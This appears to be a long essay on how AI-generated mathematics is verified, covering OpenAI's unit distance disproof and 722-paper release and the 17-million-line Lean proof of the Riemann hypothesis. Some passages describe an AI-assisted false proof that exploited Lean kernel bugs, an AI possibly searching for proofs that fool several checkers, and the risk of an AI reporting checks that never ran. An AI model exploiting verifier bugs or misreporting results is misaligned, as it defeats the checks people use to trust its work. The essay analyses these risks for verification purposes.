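In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI models had disproved a famous conjecture and that nine outside mathematicians had checked the proof. The schoolteacher's news story was much like this announcement. In October the company posted 722 papers in one day, more than half of them without Lean code. Nobody could have found nine readers for each paper.

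### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. If neighbouring grid points are a fifth of a unit apart, every point well inside the grid has 12 others exactly one unit away. Four are five steps along a grid line, and the other eight are three steps in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Finer grids can do better. With a spacing of 1/√325, each inner point has 24 such partners, because 325 is a sum of two squares in three different ways.

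The number of partners keeps growing as the grid gets finer, but very slowly. As Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, recall, Erdős used grids to show that n points can have at least

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, for some positive constant c. The fraction c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that for every ε > 0 the count stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. He could prove only a much weaker limit, a constant times n^(3/2), using the fact that two circles of radius 1 cross in at most two points.

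OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by finding an infinite family of arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. According to Scientific American, experts had mostly tried to prove the conjecture, and the few who looked for a counterexample were unlikely to try such a tedious route without a hint that it would work. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine readers, told the magazine that AI systems "can play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians can.

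### The nine readers

OpenAI chose the several mathematicians who checked the result before the company announced it. It gave them early access, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), and solicited their companion paper, according to Scientific American.

OpenAI had good reason to be careful, because in October 2025 it had said that a model had solved ten open Erdős problems when the model had only found existing solutions in the literature. *The Verification Problem* (Korbonits, 2026) recounts that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website tracking Erdős's problems, publicly corrected the claim. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the backlash against Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, who had made the claim in a post that is no longer online.

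Bloom was one of the nine readers in May. His endorsement counts for a lot by Goldman's test, because he had already contradicted OpenAI in public when it was wrong. The problem belongs to discrete geometry, but the disproof depends on ideas from number theory. The nine included combinatorialists such as Noga Alon and Timothy Gowers and number theorists such as Tsimerman and Melanie Matchett Wood, so they were less likely to share a blind spot than nine people trained in the same subject.

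Alon and colleagues describe their paper as a "short, digested, human-verified version" of the counterexample. They vouch for this version, whose proof takes up about four pages, and not for every line the model wrote. This is better evidence for the theorem than a line-by-line approval of the original would be. If the four pages are right, the conjecture is false even if the model's text contains slips, and any mathematician with the right background can read four pages. The rest of the paper consists of personal reflections by each of the nine. Gowers, for example, called the result a milestone in AI mathematics. A reader could reject these expert opinions about the result's importance without doubting the proof.

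Few results get this much attention. OpenAI quotes a 2005 book that calls the question "possibly the best known (and simplest to explain) problem in combinatorial geometry", and Erdős had offered $500 for an answer. A mathematician who agreed to check the disproof could expect a fairly short job and a place in the history of a famous problem. A referee for a 60-page paper on an obscure question gets neither, and usually stays anonymous.

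In August OpenAI followed with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). Complete code was still manageable for ten results, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that their main Lean files contained no "sorry" in place of a proof.

### 722 papers in a day

The October papers cover 372 problems, and each lists "OpenAI" as its author. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result used roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking on average. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%.

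In one of the most striking results, the model proved that a formula mathematicians use to estimate the number of primes below x is never off by much more than x^(7/8). Tim Santens, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), wrote that he had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction". Another contributor, Roman Sauer, recognised one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two problems that he considered very far apart, and called the solutions deeply creative. Their reactions are good evidence that the papers contain serious mathematics, but both men wrote within about three days of the release, and nobody can check many long proofs in that time.

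OpenAI had earlier approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they instead set up an independent, unpaid one, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Gowers and Wood, two of the May readers, belong to it. The group published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a week before the release, drawing on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It asked AI companies to formalise proofs as far as possible, publish their prompts, and disclose how many problems of similar difficulty their models had failed to solve.

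OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). But Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs.

Outsiders can judge the successes better if they know how many of the failures were convincing but wrong proofs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model wrote such proofs for 1,000 of the 3,600 or so problems it did not solve, and that OpenAI's own checks caught 98% of them. The other 20 would have been in the release. If the model had instead admitted failure on nearly all of the unsolved problems, far fewer wrong proofs would have been released. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened if they know only that the model tried 4,000 problems.

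OpenAI withdrew three papers on 7 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error broke the argument in one and the other two relied on the same faulty construction. By 10 October the company had repaired 14 other papers, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

Together these make up 2.4% of the papers, counting only problems found within four days. The three withdrawals also show that errors in the release can spread. One of its most important papers, about whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new results in the release. A referee who approved the paper's 62 pages would still have to trust those two results.

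### What the Lean code covers

Counts of the papers with Lean code differ. On Xena, Kevin Buzzard writes that around 45% of the 722 papers have it, which would be about 325, but later in the same post he refers to 290 theorems with code, or 40%. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure as 300 results out of 719 papers, or 42%. Some of the difference may come from whether people count papers or theorems, and OpenAI had said it would add more code over time.

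Buzzard also found that about 38 of the 290 pieces of code neither state nor prove the main theorem of the paper. His impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were complete. That leaves roughly 250 papers, about 35% of the release, in which the code at least appears to be about the main result.

His example is paper 194, on Lech's conjecture, which has been open since 1960. The conjecture is about multiplicity, a number that measures how complicated a shape is at one point. For instance, it is 1 where a curve is smooth and 2 where a curve simply crosses itself. Lech conjectured that multiplicity cannot go down when mathematicians enlarge the algebra describing the point in a certain well-behaved way. The paper is supposed to prove this in full generality, but Lean has confirmed only its Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers an impressive achievement in itself.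 Checking the proof of the full conjecture still requires either more Lean code or a human referee.

A reader could easily assume that the code in these cases proved the main theorem, though OpenAI never said so. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on Lance Fortnow's website, puts a "Lean" badge on each family of papers for which OpenAI has supplied a formalisation. Someone who sees the badge still has to find out which paper the code belongs to and what it proves. The guide also quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

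Even where the code is about the right theorem, people still have to check that the formal statement matches the paper. On 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed any of these matches. A month later Buzzard wrote that people had still not done the necessary tests for many of the papers, although he had no reason to think any would fail. By contrast, the formal statement of the result about primes is nine lines long and uses a definition from Mathlib, and somebody outside OpenAI replicated the check within four days.

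Nobody appears to have published a count of how many of the 722 papers a person has read from beginning to end.

### Why wrong AI proofs are hard to spot

Mathematicians had already learned from a project called First Proof how much work such papers can be. Its organisers give AI systems problems whose solutions they have not yet published, so that a model cannot find the answer in the literature. For the first round, in February 2026, they chose ten lemmas from their own unreleased papers and gave the AI systems a week to prove them. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reports that OpenAI and Google each posted responses to all ten. Five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google's appeared to be correct, though experts disagreed about one of Google's six. The other nine responses failed.

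The errors were unlike those that people usually make. A model might cite a published theorem but overstate it, for example by applying a theorem about primes above 3 to every prime. Or it might make the crucial mistake deep in a long, dull calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said he was tempted to object that "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!"

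Referees often pass over plausible steps, which works fairly well with human authors because a person who writes fluently about a technical subject has usually understood it. Fluency is much weaker evidence of understanding in an AI proof, so referees have to check steps they would normally take on trust. The Fields medallist Martin Hairer, interviewed in Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), said that it takes "quite a lot of effort to convince yourself it's right". At the time, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) also noted that correctness on these problems is hard to establish without expert review.

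For the second round, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard in June to grade four AI systems on ten new problems. At least one system solved seven of them. A few solutions were flawless and some failed.

The October model is much stronger than the ones that took part in February, so it's unlikely that nine in 20 of OpenAI's papers are wrong. But a lower error rate doesn't make the remaining errors easier to find. It may also make referees less attentive, since someone who has read 30 correct proofs in a row will probably read the next one faster.

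### How long the reading would take

A rough calculation gives the size of the queue. The time in years is

(papers × readers per paper × hours per reading) ÷ (volunteers × hours each volunteer gives per year).

The hours per reading come from Greiffenhagen's interviews. A typical reading takes about nine hours, some referees had spent 50, and the longest case took six weeks, which would be 240 hours at an ordinary working pace. The number of volunteers is a guess. If 500 qualified mathematicians each gave 50 hours a year on top of their usual refereeing, they would provide 25,000 hours a year.

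| Readers per paper | Hours per reading | Total hours | Time for 500 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6,500 | 3 months |
| 1 | 50 | 36,100 | 17 months |
| 1 | 240 | 173,300 | 7 years |
| 9 | 50 | 324,900 | 13 years |

The second row is probably the most realistic for a careful check. These papers are about hard open problems, some are very long (the one on primes has 199 pages), and First Proof suggests that AI proofs need more care than most. Brendan Hassett of Brown University said that the write-up he knew best made little sense on a quick read. The last row shows what it would take to give every paper as many readers as the unit distance proof.

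Lean code shortens the queue, but only about 250 of the papers have suitable code. If a volunteer needs just two hours to compare the formal statement with the paper for each of these, and the other 470 still take 50 hours each, the total falls from 17 months to just under a year.

These averages also hold only if any volunteer can read any paper. At 50 hours a paper, each volunteer can read one a year. The guide on Fortnow's site lists 73 papers in theoretical computer science and 50 in combinatorics, and both fields could probably find that many volunteers. A narrow specialism might have only five possible readers, the number one of Greiffenhagen's editors mentioned. If OpenAI had released ten papers in such an area and all five people agreed to help, reading them all would take two years.

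The 372 results took the model the equivalent of about 1,100 hours, at three hours each, and a company can run many copies of a model at once. AI systems could also do some of the reading. They would be most useful as an independent check if they were quite different from the model that wrote the proofs, for the same reason that a referee should not be the author's closest colleague.

### Solved on the day of release

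In June 2026, before the October release, a group of mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration, a set of guidelines for using AI in mathematics ethically and transparently. Johnson reported that it had more than 2,300 signatories by mid-June. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist and historian of computing at Leiden University who helped write it, told her that mathematicians may spend more of their time choosing research directions and judging which ideas are deep. Reading other people's proofs would then become a larger part of the job.

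Two weeks after the release, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry discussed authors' responsibility at a Harvard summit. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that, unless authors have divided a paper into clear roles, they should together understand it in detail and take responsibility for its claims. It adds that neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this responsibility. It is hard to see how "OpenAI" could meet that standard as the author of 722 papers.

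Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, complains in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that people treated the problems as solved on the day OpenAI released the papers, before mathematicians could examine them. He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". He says he doesn't know a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

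The obvious reply is that anyone can run the code, including OpenAI's rivals and mathematicians who dislike the company and would enjoy finding a mistake. Unlike in May, nobody had to wait for an invitation. Friedman's standard also seems too strict. Few mathematicians have studied the proof of every theorem they use, and Hardwig's argument that they can still reasonably believe those theorems applies whether people or a kernel did the checking.

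But this reply covers only about a third of the papers, and only once somebody has confirmed that the formal statements are right. For the other 470 or so, Friedman's complaint seems correct. On release day, readers could rely only on OpenAI's word and whatever confidence they had in an unreleased model. AGMAI had asked companies to state clearly how much of each paper they had formalised. If news reports had used "solved" only for results with complete code and a formal statement that someone had checked, there would have been much less to complain about.

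Friedman also points out that a proof is traditionally part of a dialogue where a sceptic raises objections and the author has to answer them. Katz and Wiles had such a dialogue about Fermat's Last Theorem. A mathematician who gets stuck on page 40 of an OpenAI paper has no named author to write to. She can ask an AI system to explain the step, but a fluent answer would leave her with the same problem that First Proof exposed.

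### Who gets read first

A group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release and wrote, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) compares this to G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had asked him to prove all those identities. He is confident that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 results, they could do all sorts of new things with them. He is probably right, but mathematicians would first have to spend the hours needed to understand them. The 25,000 hours a year in the estimate above would be enough to referee about 2,800 ordinary papers.

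OpenAI gains the most from this arrangement. It gets the attention of the world's best mathematicians, and people it doesn't pay do much of the checking. AGMAI strongly urged companies not to use mathematical results to market their models. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on major AI results, which would pay for some of the work. AGMAI wanted existing nonprofits to distribute such money. If OpenAI decides which results get a workshop and who attends, it will be choosing its own checkers, as it did in May.

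Some of the readers gain as well. The Harvard report recommends giving mathematicians credit for turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics. This is a sensible way to reward work that journals have tended to undervalue, but it gives people another reason to pick famous results. News organisations can have a stake too. The Washington Post disclosed in Johnson's article that it has a content partnership with OpenAI.

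The people who lose out include mathematicians who submit ordinary papers, who may wait longer for a referee, and graduate students whose thesis problems OpenAI's model has just solved. A student who had spent three years on a problem might be the best-qualified person to check the model's answer, and would have mixed feelings if it were correct.

Checking the most famous claims first makes some sense, because more mathematicians will build on them. But a successful check of a famous result is little evidence about the other papers, because OpenAI probably takes the most care over results it expects people to examine. It says the result on primes, for instance, did not come from its standard procedure, so confirming that proof is weak evidence about the hundreds that did.

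Outsiders would learn more from a random sample. Suppose mathematicians picked 50 of the unformalised papers at random, read each for 50 hours, and found no serious error. If 6% or more of the unformalised papers were seriously wrong, the chance of that result would be less than 5% (0.94^50 is about 0.045). The work would take 2,500 hours, a tenth of what the 500 volunteers could give in a year. The 722 papers are public, so nobody would need OpenAI's permission to draw the sample. First Proof already has some of the right features, because mathematicians choose the problems and OpenAI doesn't pick the graders, although the organisers planned to pay for grading partly with donations from AI companies.

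## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model, Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, and nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. A day later the people who develop and use Lean announced that they had "full confidence" in it. By comparison, the referees of the Kepler proof worked for four years before their leader was 99% certain it was correct.

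### The hypothesis

For a number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ and so on for ever. When s is 2, the total is π²/6, or about 1.645. As Dunn (2026) explains in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, Leonhard Euler found that a product with one factor for each prime gives the same total, so the function carries information about the primes. Mathematicians later extended it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and these are called the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the remaining zeros have real part 1/2.

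The farther the zeros are from that line, the larger the error can be in the usual formula for counting primes. One of OpenAI's October papers had shown that, in counting the primes up to x, the formula is never off by much more than x^(7/8). The Riemann hypothesis lowers this bound to about x^(1/2), the best possible. For the primes below 10¹⁶, the bound falls from roughly 100 trillion to roughly 100 million.

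### Code without a paper

Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) reports that the note came with 175,187 files, which contained around 819,000 theorems and lemmas but no comments. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a version in ordinary prose, but it ran past 250,000 pages and Alpöge chose not to publish it. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

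The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge called the cynical interpretation of the timing false and said he had consulted the company about it. The schoolteacher can't judge whether that's true, but she doesn't need to, because once the files were public nobody had to rely on his honesty or Anthropic's.

The outline of the argument is fairly simple. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, the hard part is to show that certain weighted sums over the primes stay below roughly x^(1/2) at every point of some very long stretches of numbers. A zero with real part 0.6, for example, would eventually push such a sum above that bound, so there are no zeros to the right of the critical line. The zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line, so there are none to the left either.

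The proof gets the ceiling by using a chain of about √x theta lifts, each of which turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits this idea to Claude. Mathematicians already understood the other steps well, and nearly all of the difficulty is in getting the ceiling.

### The four checks

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard wrote on the Xena blog that people should ask four questions about any Lean proof written by AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four.

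His first question is whether the formal statement matches the theorem that mathematicians have in mind. In slightly different notation, his example of one that doesn't is:

```
import Mathlib

def FermatStatement : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 2 < k → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's counting numbers, written ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it because the code only states the claim and doesn't prove it.

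Mathlib already had a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so Alpöge did not have to write one. It uses Mathlib's name for the zeta function, riemannZeta. If riemannZeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s must be 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, even though the zeta function is undefined at 1.

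Specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition before anyone had a proof to defend, and people read it again by hand after the release. They were looking for a statement that was too easy to prove, which would be the opposite of Buzzard's mistake. If someone had defined riemannZeta as a function that is never zero, the hypothesis would be trivially true and Lean would accept a short proof. As with Mathlib's definition of primes, people would probably have noticed such a mistake when familiar theorems failed.

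Better evidence came from a theorem that doesn't mention the zeta function. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an earlier formalisation to get Robin's inequality, which mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the sum of a number's divisors. For every whole number n above 5,040, this sum is less than

1.781 × n × log(log n),

where 1.781 is a rounded constant. The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,877. If Mathlib had the wrong zeta function, it would be very surprising to get a correct theorem about divisors out of it. People who know no complex analysis can read the formal statement of Robin's inequality, so many more of them can check it.

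Four other theorems in the release were less protected against errors in their formal statements. They generalise the hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are distributed in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a map of the code, Alpöge's files include their own formal statements of these four theorems, so someone had to compare them with the textbooks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to an explanation of why the formal statements express the intended theorems.

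Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles. Compiling catches missing files and steps that Lean rejects. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, was among the first and kept a public log of his checks. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors. He also found that the 8,322 Mathlib files behind the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had tampered with the library.

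Compiling is a weak test by itself. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* gives seven tiny files that all compile, although five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and another treats 1 as a prime. Two of the tricks depend on an extra axiom or a placeholder. To check for these, Sutherland had Lean list every axiom behind Alpöge's theorems, and there were only three, all standard. Three of the other tricks use misleading definitions, which no kernel catches.

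Buzzard therefore also asks whether the code proves the right statement. A dishonest author could write this:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := True

theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis :=
  trivial
```

A proof can be valid and use the right names even if its "hypothesis" is just the word True. Someone could hide such a substitution almost anywhere in 17 million lines. To rule it out, volunteers wrote a short file that contains only the intended statements and imports only Mathlib. Two programs, Comparator and con-leche, then compared everything those statements depend on with what Alpöge's code had proved, and both found that they matched. People could therefore read the short file and ignore the 17 million lines.

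Finally, the volunteers checked whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. They exported the proof as a plain list of logical steps, which cannot run as a program and so cannot interfere with the checker. They then gave the list to several proof checkers written by different people in different programming languages. This went quickly on 20 November, according to Sutherland's log.

| Program | What it checked | Result | Finished (UTC) |
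|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Compiled all 175,187 files | No errors | 16:43 |
| leanchecker (Lean's own kernel) | Every file again, one by one | No rejections | about 18:17 |
| nanoda | The exported proof | Accepted | 19:05 |
| con-leche | The exported proof | Accepted | 21:19 |
| lean4lean | Every file, one by one | Accepted | about 21:55 |

Five files hit lean4lean's limit on the number of steps, but passed when Sutherland raised it. Older versions of con-leche and its sister program, con-ron, couldn't read one of the definitions in the proof and gave no verdict.

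The communities may also have issued their certificate slightly early. They listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had accepted the exported proof, but Maier wrote that the runs he was following had not finished on the morning of 22 November. Buzzard was still waiting for the full Comparator run. This mattered little, because the same kernel had already accepted every file separately.

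On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted *grh-lean*, a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran Comparator in its strictest mode on this proof. After five hours, all six kernels had accepted it and all five statements matched.

### A false proof that fooled two checkers

The volunteers had good reason to use more than one kernel. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, the main independent checker.

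The disproof was invalid because it exploited a gap in how Lean's kernel handles a definition nested inside another, as Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The kernel built and checked a simplified version of the inner definition that left out some parts of the original, so a proof could hide an invalid expression in those parts. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of False, the statement that is never true. Anything follows from False, so the same gap would have let someone prove any statement, including the Riemann hypothesis and its negation. De Moura's team issued a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

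nanoda did not have this bug. It had a different one, which its developer had fixed a week before Gopinathan reported Lean's, and the disproof had gone through an older copy. The invalid expression that Lean's kernel skipped happened to be one that the old nanoda accepted. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts the value of a second checker. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught a false proof that had got past a kernel. He compares using one to towing a spare car that doesn't work either. De Moura replies, in effect, that the disproof needed two separate bugs and that up-to-date software would have stopped it. He adds that a researcher at OpenAI then used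 an AI system to find several other bugs in Lean's kernel, all of which nanoda caught.

Both of them have a point. The earlier calculation about nine readers treated errors as accidental, and two unrelated programs will rarely fail on the same proof by accident. But someone trying to cheat can search for a proof that both programs wrongly accept, and AI systems are good at searching. Extra checkers therefore help less against cheating than against honest mistakes, though each one makes the search harder.

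The July bug matters for the Riemann proof because it could only be reached by sending a definition straight to the kernel without Lean's usual checks, and some of Alpöge's code also skips checks of that kind. This is legitimate, but it leaves the kernel as the only safeguard. But Joachim Breitner, a developer at Lean FRO, writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he had not yet seen an AI system try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

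Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead people. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a screenshot of a bogus proof, a few lines long, with Lean's blue ticks beside it. The fault was in a function that cuts pieces out of text, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. Ticks on a screen would therefore have been poor evidence, so it was important that separate programs also checked the exported proof.

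### Proof checkers with proofs of their own

The obvious remedy for bugs in a proof checker is to prove that the checker is correct. Mario Carneiro had been working on this for years with lean4lean, but had not finished. Breitner, who was on leave, looked for a quicker route. On 30 July he described to Claude a checker that would justify each step in set theory as it ran. After a few weeks the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow, and he abandoned it.

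His next attempt became con-leche. Claude wrote the program and proved it correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes Breitner's supervision of this work as heavy. The correctness proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, all of it can be interpreted in set theory so that every theorem is true. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a proof of False, since no interpretation makes False true. The program is also fast, and checked Alpöge's whole proof in three and a quarter minutes on 64 processor threads.

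The guarantee still depends on several things, including the consistency of set theory, which mathematicians assume anyway. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) cites a 1997 result on translating ordinary set theory into a logic like Lean's, and back again if one also assumes that certain very large sets exist. People who trust set theory with those extra sets therefore have little reason to worry about Lean's logic.

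Another is the compiler, the software that turns con-leche into something a computer can run. Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are very unlikely to share a bug, so a proof that passes both programs probably hasn't exploited a bug in either compiler.

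The checking is also partly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. If the kernel has another bug, it might have accepted a faulty correctness proof. But for a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis to be accepted as a result, con-leche would have to contain a mistake, its correctness proof would have to trigger the kernel's bug by accident, and Alpöge's proof would have to exploit con-leche's mistake and also pass the checks by nanoda and lean4lean.

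Hardware can fail too, but dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines and got the same exported proof, which random faults would not produce.

Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof could be wrong only if all of the checking programs had failed. He is right about the proof, but the programs cannot check whether the zeta function was defined correctly. A careful outsider therefore also has to trust the people who vetted the definition, or read it herself.

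### Claude on both sides

A sceptic could fairly ask whether Claude was checking its own work. Claude helped to find the proof and write the code, and it also wrote con-leche. Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets the model operate a computer, and Sernau's shorter proof came from Anthropic staff and Claude.

Claude ran Sutherland's checks, and Sutherland published the logs, the commands, and the exported proof, along with a hash for each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. Anyone can download the same file and run the same program. If Claude had made a mistake or reported a success that never happened, the next person to run the program would have discovered it, and many people ran it that weekend.

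A flaw in con-leche is a more interesting possibility, since the model that wrote the proof might be able to exploit weaknesses in a program written by a similar model. But Chris Bailey's nanoda and Carneiro's lean4lean both accepted the proof, as did Lean's official kernel. The case for the proof would be very strong even without con-leche.

So Claude's involvement does little damage to trust in the result. Independence matters most when a check depends on judgement that outsiders can't repeat. The twelve Kepler referees could have been biased without anyone finding out, whereas a rival company could contradict a biased run of nanoda in half an hour. A detailed log from someone who used no Anthropic product at any stage would still be worth having, because it would take so little effort to produce. The people who certified the proof had an interest too, since Lean's developers want people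 to trust Lean, but outsiders can repeat their check as well.

Claude's work deserves more suspicion where people can't check it by rerunning something. If Claude writes a formal statement or explains the proof in English, a person has to judge whether the result is correct. People had already written and reviewed the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis itself.

### Who has a big enough computer?

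Not everyone has a computer that can rerun a proof this long. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of code before the announcement. He put them in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because code written by AI could in theory delete his files. The computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the code until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

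The proof then compiled, though it took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib, and Comparator confirmed the statement. Xena's *FLT* (2026) also explains that Anthropic's main argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, while an older formal proof by other people covers the smaller ones. A human referee would have to check that the two proofs left out no exponent. Lean checks this automatically, because the full theorem won't compile if a case is missing.

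Buzzard wrote that mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" about the theorem from the work, since he was already 99.9% sure of it and most number theorists were completely sure. He was the obvious person to ask because he had spent years on his own formalisation. But Anthropic chose him and supplied the machine, much as OpenAI chose its nine readers in May. The difference is that Anthropic then published the code, so other people with large machines could repeat his check.

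Outsiders checked the Riemann proof on university computers from the start. Sutherland estimates that running Comparator on the exported proof takes about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk. Running con-leche takes about 50 gigabytes of memory. Most laptops can't handle either, but a mathematics department easily can, as can anyone who rents a server for an afternoon. Sernau's version has only 794 files.

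Computing power could become a bigger obstacle later. De Moura mentions one Lean project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion, and says current methods of outside checking won't work at that scale. If only a few companies have the computing power to rerun a proof, outsiders will again have to decide which of them to believe.

### Is it a proof if nobody understands it?

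A year before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said in an interview that a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be a proof, and added, "I just don't care that that exists." Cutts (2026), who quotes him in *AI is turning math into a science*, disagrees and argues that anyone who accepts Lean as a reliable tool has to accept that this is a proof. She calculates that reading all 17 million lines at an ordinary pace would take 13 years of full-time work, but thinks nobody needs to. She compares the change to astronomy, saying that mathematicians used to be both the telescope and the astronomer but now have an instrument.

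The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede make the fullest case against her view in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that mathematicians can understand ordinary proofs, share them, and take ideas from them, though they admit that these proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. Mathematicians can also, in principle, go through an ordinary proof alone, which gives them a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word. De Toffoli and Duede argue that 17 million unreadable lines don't give them such a reason.

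In Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman makes a related point with an example from the writer David Bessis. A straight line can cross a circle at most twice. If you try to refute this by picturing a line that crosses it three times, you will fail, and the way you fail will convince you that it's true. Friedman thinks mathematicians sharpen their intuition through this sort of doubt, and a certificate from Lean gives them nothing to practise on. A student could learn from the certificate that no line crosses a circle three times without ever trying to picture one.

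This is the argument between Tymoczko and Teller again, over a much larger proof, and Teller still seems right about what counts as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede's point about trust is also weaker than it looks. A mathematician who runs nanoda herself isn't taking Alpöge's word. She does depend on Bailey's program and her computer, like someone looking through a telescope. That is weaker than having surveyed the proof but much better than having read about it in the news.

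"Empty" is also too strong, because thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now use them without that assumption even if they never understand Alpöge's argument. And a proof that people can read may still be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Brian Conrad, a leading number theorist, had been reading Masullo's proof for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that several people, with help from AI models, had found problems in it.

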